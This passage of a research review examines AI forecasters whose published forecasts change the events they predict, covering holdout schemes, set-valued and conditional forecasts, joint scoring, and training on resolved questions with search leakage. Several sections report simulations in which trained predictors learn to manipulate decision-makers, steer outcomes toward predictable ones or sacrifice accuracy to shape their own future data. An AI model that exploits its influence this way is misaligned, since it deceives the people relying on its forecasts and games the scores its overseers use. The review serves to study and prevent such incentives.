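Here *N* is the total number of patients and *n* is the number in the holdout set. *k*₁ is the average loss for a patient without a score, for instance the chance of falling ill. *k*₂(*n*) is the average loss for a patient whose score comes from *n* holdout patients, and it falls as *n* grows. Withholding the score from one more patient raises that patient's average loss by *k*₁ − *k*₂(*n*) but slightly improves the score for everyone who still gets one. The best holdout size is the one at which that patient's added loss equals the total gain to the others.

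Suppose the avoidable error falls in proportion to 1/*n*, so that *k*₂(*n*) = *c* + *a*/*n*. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives

*n* = √(*aN*/(*k*₁ − *c*)).

The best size for a holdout set grows in proportion to the square root of the population. With 100 times as many patients, the set should be 10 times as large, so the share of patients in it falls to a tenth of what it was.

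As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the forecasting service's readers have an average Brier score of 0.22 when they guess without a forecast, and that a model trained on *n* questions scores 0.18 + 5/*n*. For 10,000 questions, the best number to withhold is √(5 × 10,000/0.04), or about 1,118, which is 11%. For a million questions, it is about 1.1%. With 10,000 questions, withholding 5% would raise the total Brier score by less than 2% above the minimum, but withholding 1% would raise it by 22%. This fits the advice of Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues to err towards a larger group. The formula assumes that each version of the model learns from a single batch, so an operator that could reuse older batches would need to withhold less.

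Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. They consider a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score refitted every five years, so *N* is 400,000. The best holdout set has 10,271 women, about 2.6% of the total, with an expected 8,172 cases over the five years. A second estimation method gives 13,313 women and 8,164 cases, so the exact size makes little difference near the optimum. Without access to the original patient data, they used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more patients, so these figures are only a guide.

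Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that withholding a medical score can harm people. They argue that a holdout set confines the harm to the people in it, whereas a biased score harms everyone who relies on it. Under their assumptions about how risks drift over time, they prove that total harm can grow more slowly than the population with holdout sets, but grows at least in proportion to the population if statisticians either never update the score or refit it to treated patients. Holdout sets are still unsuitable where it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score. In forecasting, that might rule out withholding a flood warning, but it clearly doesn't rule out withholding a forecast of a film's box-office takings.

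Doctors may also learn which factors affect the score and use that knowledge when treating patients who have no score. Similarly, readers who have seen ten forecasts of trouble at regional banks can guess the eleventh, even if it is withheld. Randomising whole hospitals, or whole topics in forecasting, reduces this problem but gives the operator fewer independent draws. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) also finds that letting patients volunteer for the hold-out set can bias the score, while withholding scores without consent may damage trust in the health system. A forecasting service could avoid the second problem by telling its subscribers that it withholds some forecasts at random.

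### A forecast for a world without the forecast

The main objection to scoring only unread forecasts is that the model learns to predict what happens when nobody reads its forecast. Suppose a disease outbreak has a 60% chance of reaching a city if nobody reads a forecast. If a forecast *p* is published, the health authority takes precautions, and the chance falls to 0.6 − 0.5*p*.

A model trained only on withheld forecasts learns to answer 60%, the chance of the event when no forecast is published. Publishing that answer lowers the chance to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, half the forecast. A forecast of 40% would stay correct after publication, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same error in an experiment with 26 fictional companies, where their oracle predicted profits correctly only when nobody saw its predictions.

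The stadium vote didn't have this problem, because its unread probability was 70% and publishing that number would not have changed it. The error appears when publishing the unread probability would change how likely the event is.

In the outbreak, the safeguard makes the public record worse. The published 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.30, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. If the operator scored released forecasts in the usual way, the best announcement would be 42.5%, with an expected score of about 0.239. This announcement would be slightly dishonest, but much closer than 60% to what happens.

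Whether this matters depends on the reader. For a health authority that wants to know how bad things will be if it does nothing, 60% is the right answer. Holtman notes that people who ask about future risks generally want the predictions to be self-defeating. The city is also safer after the 60% forecast, with a 30% risk instead of the 40% that follows the self-consistent one. But a hospital manager deciding how many beds to keep free needs to know the risk after the authority has acted, and 60% is too high for that. The operator could label the forecast as the chance if nobody responds, but she would still have to estimate how much the authority's response lowers the risk.

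### Publishing a range

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that once people have read the answer, the counterfactual forecast "describes the wrong world". He accepts that forecasts influence people, since people consult a forecaster in order to be influenced. But he worries that when several forecasts are self-consistent, as in the newspaper's bank run, a capable model might learn to choose the one that leads to an outcome it prefers.

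His solution is to publish a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule, so the model has nothing to choose. Readers may take seriously the whole set or only part of it, and each reaction gives the event some probability. A set qualifies if it contains exactly the probabilities that these reactions could produce. The forecaster reports the smallest set that qualifies, and Knaster and Tarski's theorem about ordered collections guarantees that a smallest one exists.

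For the outbreak, we can start with an empty range and widen it as needed, without leaving gaps. The chance is 60% with no forecast, so we include 60%. If readers act on 60%, the chance falls to 30%, so we extend the range to cover 30% to 60%. Suppose readers who adopt any part of this range respond to the midpoint of that part. The chance is then between 30% and 45%, which is already in the range, so we stop. The forecaster publishes "30% to 60%", and if readers respond to the whole range, the chance becomes 37.5%.

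Heitzig also gives a simpler formula, in which the range runs from the event's probability if nobody reads the forecast to the self-consistent forecast that repeated publication would approach. This formula is valid only if a higher forecast never makes the event less likely, which is not true in the outbreak. It would give a range of 40% to 60%, but if a reader acted on 60%, the probability would be 30%, outside that range.

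The drawback is that the forecasts can be vague. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks about her start-up's chance of success, and 10%, 80% and 90% are all self-consistent answers. The smallest qualifying set covers roughly 10% to 26%, plus a few scattered points up to 40%, and leaves out the two optimistic forecasts. A variant that must include every self-consistent forecast gives 10% to 90%, a range the founder could have guessed without help. Somebody has to choose between the two versions in advance, and Heitzig leaves open which is better.

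The rule also requires an estimate of how people would react to every range the forecaster might publish. Heitzig suggests training a network to predict the event's probability after a given range is announced, while separate code searches for the range to publish. The operator could score these predictions on released forecasts, provided it fixed the published range first and never rewarded the network for changing it. But the operator sees outcomes only for the ranges it publishes, and Heitzig also leaves open how to estimate reactions to the others.

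### Forecasting each response separately

Another reply is to forecast the event separately for each way people might respond. Suppose the outbreak has a 60% chance of reaching the city without emergency measures and a 10% chance with them, and that an announcement of *p* makes the authority adopt the measures with probability *p*. The overall chance is then

0.6(1 − *p*) + 0.1*p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*,

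as before. But a forecaster can now say "60% without the measures, 10% with them", and both numbers stay correct whatever the authority decides after reading them. The authority can see what the measures would achieve, and the hospital manager can use whichever number applies once the decision is known.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) work out when this succeeds. They prove that if we know only which variables affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the responses named in the forecast block every path by which the forecast affects the event. For example, if families also stay at home because they read the forecast, the forecaster has to name what families do as well as what the authority decides. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard in practice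 to justify assuming that every path is blocked.

Ordinary scoring may not reward a correct forecast even when one exists. The event resolves under only one response, so the forecast for the other response is never scored. Suppose the authority adopts the measures with a probability equal to the forecast for the outbreak without them. The outbreak is easier to predict with the measures than without them: an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.09 with them and 0.24 without.

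| Announced chance without measures | Chance that the authority adopts them | Overall expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 60% | 0.150 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.128 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.090 |

If the forecaster announces that disaster is certain without the measures, the authority adopts them and nobody ever tests the claim. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honest forecasts here, even when a forecast can affect the outcome only through the responses it names.

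One of the three fixes they discuss is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, so that the same decision is best for both. In theory, this works if the decision-maker always picks the action that looks best under the forecast. But it rewards the model for the consequences of its released forecasts, which Bengio and colleagues rule out.

Another approach is to subtract an estimate of the event's unpredictability from the forecaster's error score, so that the forecaster gains nothing by making the event easier to predict. For yes-no events, the estimate requires at least two outcomes for each response that occurs, all under the same forecast. That may be possible with thousands of similar loans, but not with an outbreak in a city, which happens only once.

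The third repair is to divide each score by the probability of the response that occurred. A response that happens one time in ten then counts ten times as much when it happens, which cancels the forecaster's benefit from making it rare. The operator has to know or estimate these probabilities, and every response must have some chance of happening, which isn't true for the forecaster in the table who announces 100%.

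The lottery would also remove the incentive to steer, because a withheld forecast can't affect the authority's decision. A model trained on withheld conditional forecasts could then publish numbers that remain correct when people read them. But in the outbreak example, the authority adopts the measures only because of the forecast. If the operator withholds it, the measures never happen, and the model gets no data from which to learn the 10%.

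Authorities sometimes act without a forecast, usually because they have seen other signs of danger. The outbreaks that follow emergency measures may therefore be the worst ones, and a model trained on them could learn to predict that the measures hardly help. To correct for this, the operator would need to know what the authorities had seen before each decision.

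## Laboratory experiments on whether training exploits the influence

We can work out from theory which forecast would score best, but a training procedure might never find it. Researchers have studied this in small simulations, where they write the response function themselves and so know exactly how much each forecast changes the outcome.

### A network trained only on hidden forecasts

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their lottery on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company number *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*, so profits range from 25 to 0. If investors and customers read it, the profit is 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 when the published forecast is 6.

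The forecaster was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its only input was the company's identity, and it learned only from cases where the system had hidden its forecast. Its mean squared error fell to zero on those cases, but not on published forecasts.

Once the network has learned a company's unread profit *v*, it forecasts *v*. Publication then raises the profit to 1.3*v*, so the forecast is too low by 0.3*v*. The remaining error, the average of (0.3*v*)² over the 26 companies, is 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1. For the most profitable company, the forecast is 25 and the profit is 32.5.

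A forecast of 1.75*v* would have been correct after publication, because 0.7*v* + 0.6 × 1.75*v* = 1.75*v*. A network trained on published forecasts could therefore also have reached zero error, by forecasting 43.75 for the company that would otherwise make 25. Armstrong and O'Rourke didn't train such a network, so their experiment confirms that a network can learn from hidden forecasts alone but doesn't show whether ordinary training exploits the influence. The task was also very easy, because the profits had no randomness and the network only had to memorise 26 numbers.

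### Four learners with the same influence

Armstrong later compared four simple learners on a single self-confirming problem. At each step, a learner announces a number between −5 and 5 and then sees an outcome whose average depends on the announcement. Its loss is the squared difference between the announcement and the outcome. The announcements −2 and 4 are both self-consistent, but outcomes are much noisier after a 4, so the expected loss is 1 for −2 and 16 for 4. Armstrong also added a tiny region around 2.5, where the loss is practically zero, to represent a forecast that tricks its readers or corrupts the record.

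| How the learner chose its announcement | Where it settled | Expected loss when published |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all outcomes so far | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 or 9 |
| Best of 11 whole numbers | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| Best of 101 values, spaced 0.1 apart | 2.5 | About 0 |
| Average of outcomes after hidden announcements | 1 | 2 |

The averaging learner treated outcomes as though its announcements didn't affect them. It didn't exploit its influence, but it performed badly, and its loss was higher after it settled than in its early steps.

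The second learner spent 1,000 steps trying each whole number and then repeated the one with the lowest average loss. The third did the same with 101 values spaced more closely. These happened to include 2.5, which it announced at every step after it finished exploring.

In a tenth of the last learner's steps, the system hid the announcement and published a zero instead. The learner averaged only the outcomes from those steps and settled on 1, the average outcome after a published zero. Its announcements were wrong when people read them, since a published 1 leads to an average outcome of 2, but the planted region did not attract it.

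All four learners had the same influence over outcomes. Only the two that compared the losses following different published announcements used it, and of those two, only the one with the finer choice found the trick. Whether an AI forecaster would exploit its influence may therefore depend a good deal on what its training algorithm compares.

### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated many response functions and, without training a forecaster, calculated the forecast with the best expected Brier score for each. They then measured how far that forecast was from the truth, which gives the error of a perfectly optimised forecaster.

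They began with yes-no questions and straight-line response functions. For influence *k* up to ½, the largest error matched the theoretical limit of *k*/2, so at *k* = ½ the forecast could be wrong by as much as 25 percentage points. Above *k* = ½, the largest error falls because the forecast can't go beyond 0% or 100% and the event's probability moves closer to it.

They then tested questions with five possible answers, such as an election with five candidates. They generated 1,000 response functions at random and dropped 52 for which the calculation took more than two minutes. They measured the forecast's overall error by squaring the error in each of the five probabilities, adding the squares and taking the square root. The average was 0.100, which is about the error from overstating one candidate's chance by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. The error was 0.138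 or more in a quarter of the cases. The best-scoring forecast was further from the self-consistent one, at an average distance of 0.152.

The strength of the influence predicted the error only weakly (correlation 0.31). The position of the self-consistent forecast had a stronger but less reliable effect.

These random functions gave the forecaster far more influence than most real forecasters have. The reported averages imply a typical steepest slope of about 0.56, close to the 0.6 of the shares example and far above 0.03. The errors also measure only the incentive, because no learner had to discover the best-scoring forecast.

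### Adding an outer selection loop

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained learners on tasks where a learner could improve its score by changing its own future data.

In the first task, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is not random at the next step. The learner accepts an extra squared error of at least 0.25 now in return for an easier task later.

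The second task is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by ½ in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 a round, compared with −½ for one that always defects. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should defect.

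Ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The loss or reward formula stayed the same, but many learners now gave up immediate performance to improve their future data. This happened more when populations were large and selection was frequent.

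One reason is that the outer loop optimises over a longer period than the learners do. A learner that happens to cooperate for several rounds creates good conditions for itself, so it scores well by the next selection and the loop copies it. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection step with a different outer optimiser, the behaviour appeared only if that optimiser added up rewards over more than one step.

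But population-based training also produced cooperation when it selected after every step, so there must be another cause. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step earlier and is now receiving the reward for that. Cooperation and high rewards then go together, even though cooperating lowers the current reward. Krueger and colleagues found the same effect without an outer loop in Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time. They had to choose the starting conditions to get this result, and without those conditions the learner always defected.

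Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that makes its copy easier soon moves on and the next learner gets the benefit, so the outer loop is less likely to select the first one. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners in both tasks, and no Q-learning run ended with the learner mostly cooperating. The worst exception was a population of 10 learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

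Swapping didn't work in a simulated news service, where a network predicted which of 10 types of article each of 10 types of reader would click on. Seeing an article made readers more interested in similar ones, and readers visited more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. The outer loop made the network more accurate, but it also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Swapping had little effect on these changes. Krueger and colleagues think swapping was unsuitable here because the copies of the service become different, so the best recommendations in one are no longer the best in another. The extra change in readers appeared only with networks that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker networks couldn't exploit their influence on readers.

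An operator that keeps whichever checkpoint has the best public record is running an outer loop of this kind, so these results support Bengio and colleagues' proposed rule against selecting checkpoints that way. Context swapping would be hard to reproduce outside the laboratory, because there is only one economy and one electorate. At best, an operator could rotate its models among regions or groups of readers that don't affect each other much.

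Ordinary learners in these tasks do not exploit their influence on the data, because the benefit arrives one step later and they are set to optimize only for the current step. This offers limited reassurance about forecasting. When an operator scores a published forecast, the reward for that forecast already reflects its effect on the event.

### Scoring predictors against each other

A forecaster that gives a separate forecast for each possible response can still gain by steering the decision-maker towards the response with the most predictable result. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) tests a remedy in which two or more predictors forecast the same event and each receives its own score minus the average score of the others.

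In the outbreak example, emergency measures improve an honest forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.09. If two honest forecasters compete under zero-sum scoring, the measures improve both Brier scores by 0.15 and the difference between them stays at zero, so neither gains by alarming the authority into acting. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can guarantee an honest forecast for the best action while letting the decision-maker always take that action.

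Hudson simulated a decision-maker with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A neural network predicted the outcome of each action, and the decision-maker tended to choose the action with the best-looking forecast. A second, randomly generated network set the true probabilities of the outcomes. Hudson's training algorithm calculated how each small change in a forecast would alter the decision. Ordinary training doesn't supply this information, so the experiment made manipulation unusually easy to learn.

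Under ordinary scoring, the network learned to manipulate. Its forecasts for the chosen actions became very accurate because it was steering the decision-maker towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Hudson explains that the problem reinforces itself. When a forecast for an action is badly wrong, the network scores better if the decision-maker avoids that action, so training pushes the network to make the action look worse. Training also discourages corrections that would make the action more likely to be chosen.

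Hudson tried joint scoring with two kinds of rival. One was a copy of the network that made identical forecasts. The other was the same network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so the two forecasts differed slightly. In both versions, accuracy rose for the chosen actions and for all actions together, and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson retrained them with each version of joint scoring and, for comparison, with ordinary scoring that ignored the forecast's effect on the decision. This ordinary scoring resembles training on past events. All three methods reduced the manipulation. Joint scoring with an identical copy did about as well as ordinary scoring, because the two produce nearly the same updates. Joint scoring with two differing forecasts reduced manipulation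 faster and further, and the decision-maker also did better. Hudson suspects that this version led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions.

The results didn't change much when Hudson used the Brier score, gave the decision-maker a different rule, added more predictors or started with training on past data. But the proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and a poorly informed rival can undo the protection. On a yes-no question, a rival that always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Subtracting that constant from the other forecaster's score leaves its incentive to steer the outcome unchanged.

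The group-relative algorithm that most trainers of AI forecasters use already does something close to joint scoring. With four samples, a sample's advantage is three-quarters of the difference between its reward and the average reward of the other three. In the bank example, the 10% forecast has a reward of −0.01 if the bank stays open, and the other three average −0.163. Three-quarters of the difference is 0.115, the advantage in the earlier table. If one forecast makes the event more predictable, all four samples benefit, and the comparison cancels the part of the gain they share.

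This suggests that group-relative updates might lead to self-consistent forecasts rather than exaggerated ones. But the 60% forecast that caused a bank run would still be rewarded when the run happened, and these updates give no control over which forecast training settles on when several are self-consistent. They also wouldn't help if the operator also chose checkpoints by their public record. Hudson's experiments use a different kind of update, so the suggestion still needs testing.

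### The experiment that is missing

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language model to forecast in a simulation where its forecasts change the outcomes. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) comes closest. It copies a laboratory market in which participants' forecasts help set the price of a good, and has language models forecast that price for 50 rounds. The human participants in the original experiment earned up to 1,300 for each forecast, and nothing if they missed by seven or more. The researchers prompted the models but did not train them, so the study can show how language models behave in such a market, but not whether repeated rewards would teach them to move the price.

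*Actions Have Consequences* presents a method for detecting whether predictions affect outcomes. It covers yes-no classification, such as predicting whether a firm will become insolvent, not language models that learn from their own forecasts.

The missing experiment could be simulated, without real readers or months of waiting. Researchers could write several thousand questions about an invented country and have a program draw each answer from a known response function. They could then train four copies of one language model on these questions with the same group-relative algorithm. The program would release all of the first copy's forecasts before drawing the answers, and none of the second's. For the third, it would choose at random which forecasts to release and score only the withheld ones. The fourth copy's forecasts would all be released, as with the first, and the researchers would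 also keep whichever checkpoint scored best under those conditions.

The response functions from the earlier examples would let researchers tell the possible results apart. On questions like the stadium vote, a model that exploits its influence should drift from 70% towards 76.7%. On questions like the outbreak, a model trained on unread forecasts should answer 60%, while a self-consistent one should answer 40%. The researchers would need to repeat the training with weaker influence, down to *k* = 0.03 and zero, to find where any exaggeration disappears. They should also test the trained models on new questions that no forecast could affect, to see whether a habit of exaggerating carries over.

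### From toy learners to language models

The network that learned the 26 profits had about 3,600 adjustable parameters. Turtel and colleagues trained a forecaster with 14 billion, roughly four million times as many. Krueger and colleagues' toy experiments still show that we can't assume an outer loop is harmless just because the learners inside it are short-sighted. But experiments this small can't tell us how often the same thing would happen in a large model, and there are reasons to expect both more and less of it.

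A language model may need less practice than a toy learner to exploit its influence, since its training text includes many accounts of bank runs, market panics and self-fulfilling prophecies. Hudson points out that a model trained entirely on past events could start to use its influence after release, if it detected that its forecasts now affected outcomes. None of these simulations can test that possibility, because their learners have no information about the world outside the task.

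On the other hand, most of the simulations made influence far easier to discover than it would be in practice. They made it very strong, removed the randomness, or calculated its effect for the learner. With real events, luck makes the benefit hard to detect. Suppose the hypothetical operator, with 10,000 questions a month, publishes the honest 70% on some questions like the stadium vote and the exaggerated 76.7% on others. The operator would need about 52,000 independent questions for each forecast, or 104,000 in all, for the expected difference in average Brier score to reach two standard errors. Collecting them would take more than ten months. With *k* = 0.03, the operator would need about 190 million questions for each forecast, or 380 million in all, which would take more than 3,000 years.

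If a model can learn that exaggeration helps only by comparing scores during training, it probably won't learn to exploit weak influence. But a model that could work out from general knowledge which way to exaggerate wouldn't need the comparison.

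## Existing training systems that use questions already resolved

Few trained forecasters have had a chance to exploit their influence on outcomes, because most learn from events that are already over. For instance, trainers in October 2026 might show a model evidence from early July 2025 and ask who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July. Yulia Svyrydenko got the job fifteen months before the model answers, so its forecast cannot affect the outcome.

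The event must be over before the model makes the forecast it is rewarded for. If an operator publishes forecasts and scores them a month later, the questions have resolved by then, but readers have had a month to act on them. The operator should also avoid past questions on which an earlier version of the model published a forecast. That forecast may have helped to produce the outcome, and a new model that made a similar forecast would be rewarded for matching it.

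### Why trainers choose past events

None of the stated reasons for training on resolved questions concerns forecasts influencing outcomes. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, reject live questions because the feedback would be too slow. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, notes that a question about a US election can take years to resolve. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, value prediction markets because few other sources supply so many verified, dated answers. *AlphaBet* returns to the same event at several dates, which requires a replayable archive. An earlier paper, *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), used past tournament questions because they allowed a rigorous test.

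Levy, Turtel and colleagues, and Afifi and colleagues all take precautions against leaked information, but none mentions that a forecast could change its own outcome. Their use of resolved questions protects against this only as a side effect, and a team that chose such questions for convenience has no reason to keep them once live ones become convenient. Han and colleagues already treat reliance on old questions as a shortcoming of other systems.

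### Four trained forecasters

Three of these systems took questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on events. A contract there pays a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a 30% chance. Chandak and colleagues generated most of their questions from news articles and trained a model called OpenForecaster.

| System | Model size | Training questions | Evidence | Reward |
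|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated | Saved headlines | Negative Brier score |
| Chandak and colleagues | 8 billion | 52,183 generated and about 2,000 from the forecasting site Metaculus | Up to five passages from a news archive | Brier score, plus a bonus for naming the right answer on generated questions |
| Afifi and colleagues | 35 billion, of which 3 billion are active at a time | 2,113 from Polymarket | Web search with filters | One minus the Brier score |
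| *AlphaBet* | 106 billion, of which 12 billion are active at a time | 1,028 events from Polymarket | A dated news archive that the model searches | Negative Brier score, with penalties for badly formatted answers |

Turtel and colleagues tested their model on 1,265 later questions. Its score improved from 0.215 before training to 0.190 afterwards, with seven forecasts combined for each question. OpenAI's o1, which is probably much larger, scored 0.202, and the market price scored 0.151. It is hard to tell how much the 100,000 generated questions contributed, because a model trained only on the 10,000 real ones scored 0.199 without combining forecasts, and some of the further improvement to 0.190 may come from the combination.

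Afifi and colleagues trained a model that could make up to three web searches per question, read pages and look up financial data, all from before a cutoff 7 to 90 days before the question resolved. On 265 test questions it scored 0.254, where lower is better, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 with the same tools. That gap is too small to rank the two models on so few questions, though Afifi and colleagues present the result as beating the frontier models. Both models scored slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time, and the market price scored 0.189. The questions were hard, since they included only those with a market price between 10% and 90% at the cutoff. Training did make the model more reliable. It submitted a forecast on almost every question, up from 79%, and its average calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often the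 events happened, fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

*AlphaBet* asked for forecasts at about four dates per event, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. On events from March to May 2026, its score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores are higher than the others because many questions have several possible answers and the score adds up the squared errors for all of them. Giving every answer the same probability would score 0.771. Training on several dates per event worked better than training on one, so reusing an event does add useful training data. But the tasks for an event share one outcome, so if that outcome was a fluke, the model learns the same misleading lesson from all of them.

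OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters on 302 questions from May to August 2025. Training on past events can improve a forecaster, although the gains are modest where a market price is available for comparison.

### Why so many questions are necessary

A trainer can learn little about an event's probability from a single outcome. If an event has a 70% chance, the recorded answer is either 1 or 0, and a trainer would need about 84 similar events to estimate the probability with a standard error of five percentage points.

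Levy tested how much this noise matters, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version rewarded a small model for getting close to the right answer. Another treated the right answer as the percentage chance of a yes, drew a yes or a no at random with that chance to imitate a real event, and rewarded the model based on the draw. After 512 problems, the model trained on right answers was correct about 75% of the time. The one trained on random draws averaged about 65%, slightly below a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

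Levy's models also failed to learn from real resolved questions and ended up answering 50% to everything. Levy attributes this to noise, but according to a note added later, the training still divided rewards by their spread within each group, which weakens the result. Training has succeeded with 2,113 and 10,000 real questions, so the failure isn't general.

Levy had more success with market prices as labels. The reward was highest when the model's forecast matched the current price, and training used only the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. Models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters came closer to the prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. They had learned to agree with traders, but Levy did not score their forecasts against outcomes, so the result does not show that they forecast events better.

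These questions counted as unresolved, but the model's answers could not affect the price data, because Levy recorded each price before the model answered. An operator that collected prices after publishing its forecasts would lose this protection, since traders might have read the forecasts.

### Generating questions from the news

Forecasting sites offer a limited number of questions, and some topics are overrepresented. Chandak and colleagues note that all of the sites have too many questions about US politics, and that Polymarket also has too many about cryptocurrency prices and Manifold, another forecasting site, has too many about its users' personal lives. News archives cover far more events.

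OpenForecaster's training set began as 744,963 generated questions, three for each of 248,321 articles. The first check rejected 60% of them, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. Later steps kept only the best question from each article and removed those that gave away their answers, had numerical answers or resolved before 2024. After all the filtering, 7% of the original questions remained.

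At that rate, about five articles yield one usable question. The hypothetical operator would need roughly 48,000 articles to write 10,000 training questions a month. These would be in addition to the 10,000 live questions it answers for readers.

The most common serious error was including the answer in the question's own text, which happened in over 40% of the selected questions despite instructions to the contrary. Rewriting fixed or removed about 90% of these, and a search for the exact answer caught the rest. Chandak and colleagues found that training a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting. Training on 30,000 questions without the giveaways improved it, and training on only 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more.

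Another model that could read the source articles answered 95% of the final questions correctly, so up to one in 20 may still have a wrong or unclear answer.

Late reporting is harder to fix. Suppose a company dismisses its chief executive in January, and a question about it is based on an article from April. The question may get an April date. OpenForecaster receives articles up to a month before that date, so one from February could reveal the answer. For the test set, Chandak and colleagues searched for the earliest date on which each answer was known. Removing questions that had resolved too early left only 64% of the set. They did not repeat this check for the training set because of the cost.

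### Clues in the choice of questions

The way trainers select questions can also reveal answers. For example, a collection of resolved questions from mid-2026 might include one about whether a minister will resign before the end of 2027. The minister must have resigned, because otherwise the question would still be open. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem in their test set by using only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, but they did not apply this rule to their training questions.

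Questions written from news articles produce a different bias. A question about who will become prime minister by a certain date exists because an article reported that somebody did, so a model could learn to expect that something will happen. On prediction markets, the event asked about usually doesn't happen. In *HINDCAST*, a method for testing forecasters on past markets, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) found that 83% of 3,427 resolved Polymarket questions ended in "No". A forecaster that answered 17% to all of them would get a Brier score of about 0.14 without knowing anything about the events. Ye and colleagues therefore balanced "Yes" and "No" answers in their test.

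### Measured leaks through search

Trainers often rely on a search engine's date filter to exclude later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested this kind of filter on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026). They set the filter to the day each question opened, collected about 100 pages per question and had a language model grade how much each page revealed about the outcome.

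| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The grades are not exact. They matched human grades on 76% of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

Some pages had changed since publication. A search limited to 2021 returned a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. On other pages, the article was old but a list of related stories revealed the answer. A page about NATO was dated 2020 but reported that Finland had joined in 2023. Omissions can also reveal the answer. For example, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and includes no war answers a question about whether there would be a war by 2024.

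El Lahib and colleagues gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions. It scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. The difference is more than five times the improvement that Turtel and colleagues got from training, so the gain from even a fairly small share of leaks could be mistaken for real progress.

Leaked answers do more damage in training than in testing. If a model runs its own searches and one sample's query happens to find a page with the answer, the update makes similar queries more likely. The model would then learn to find leaks rather than to forecast.

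Better filters greatly reduce leaks. Afifi and colleagues block prediction-market sites, remove pages and lines with later dates, and have a language model judge what is left. They report that this judge made no mistakes on a set of labelled examples, but give no leak rate for the complete system. In *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasters on past events, 137 of 10,000 randomly sampled search results (1.37%) still revealed a later fact after passing the filter. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the other results.

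A leak rate of 1.37% per result can still affect many forecasts. If a model reads 30 results for a question and leaks occur independently, the chance that at least one result contains a leak is 34%. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower that figure, and many may reveal nothing useful.

Search summaries can also leak the training label. Levy found the market price, or a figure close to it, in eight of 1,024 summaries (0.8%), and that price was the label.

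El Lahib and colleagues recommend using saved copies of web pages with reliable dates. OpenForecaster and *AlphaBet* use such an archive, made of monthly snapshots of news sites. The archive limits what the model can search, and some major outlets, including Reuters and the Associated Press, no longer allow it to copy their articles. An operator with a live service could build its own archive by saving the evidence for each question on the day the question opens, when no page can contain the answer.

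### A supply that ages

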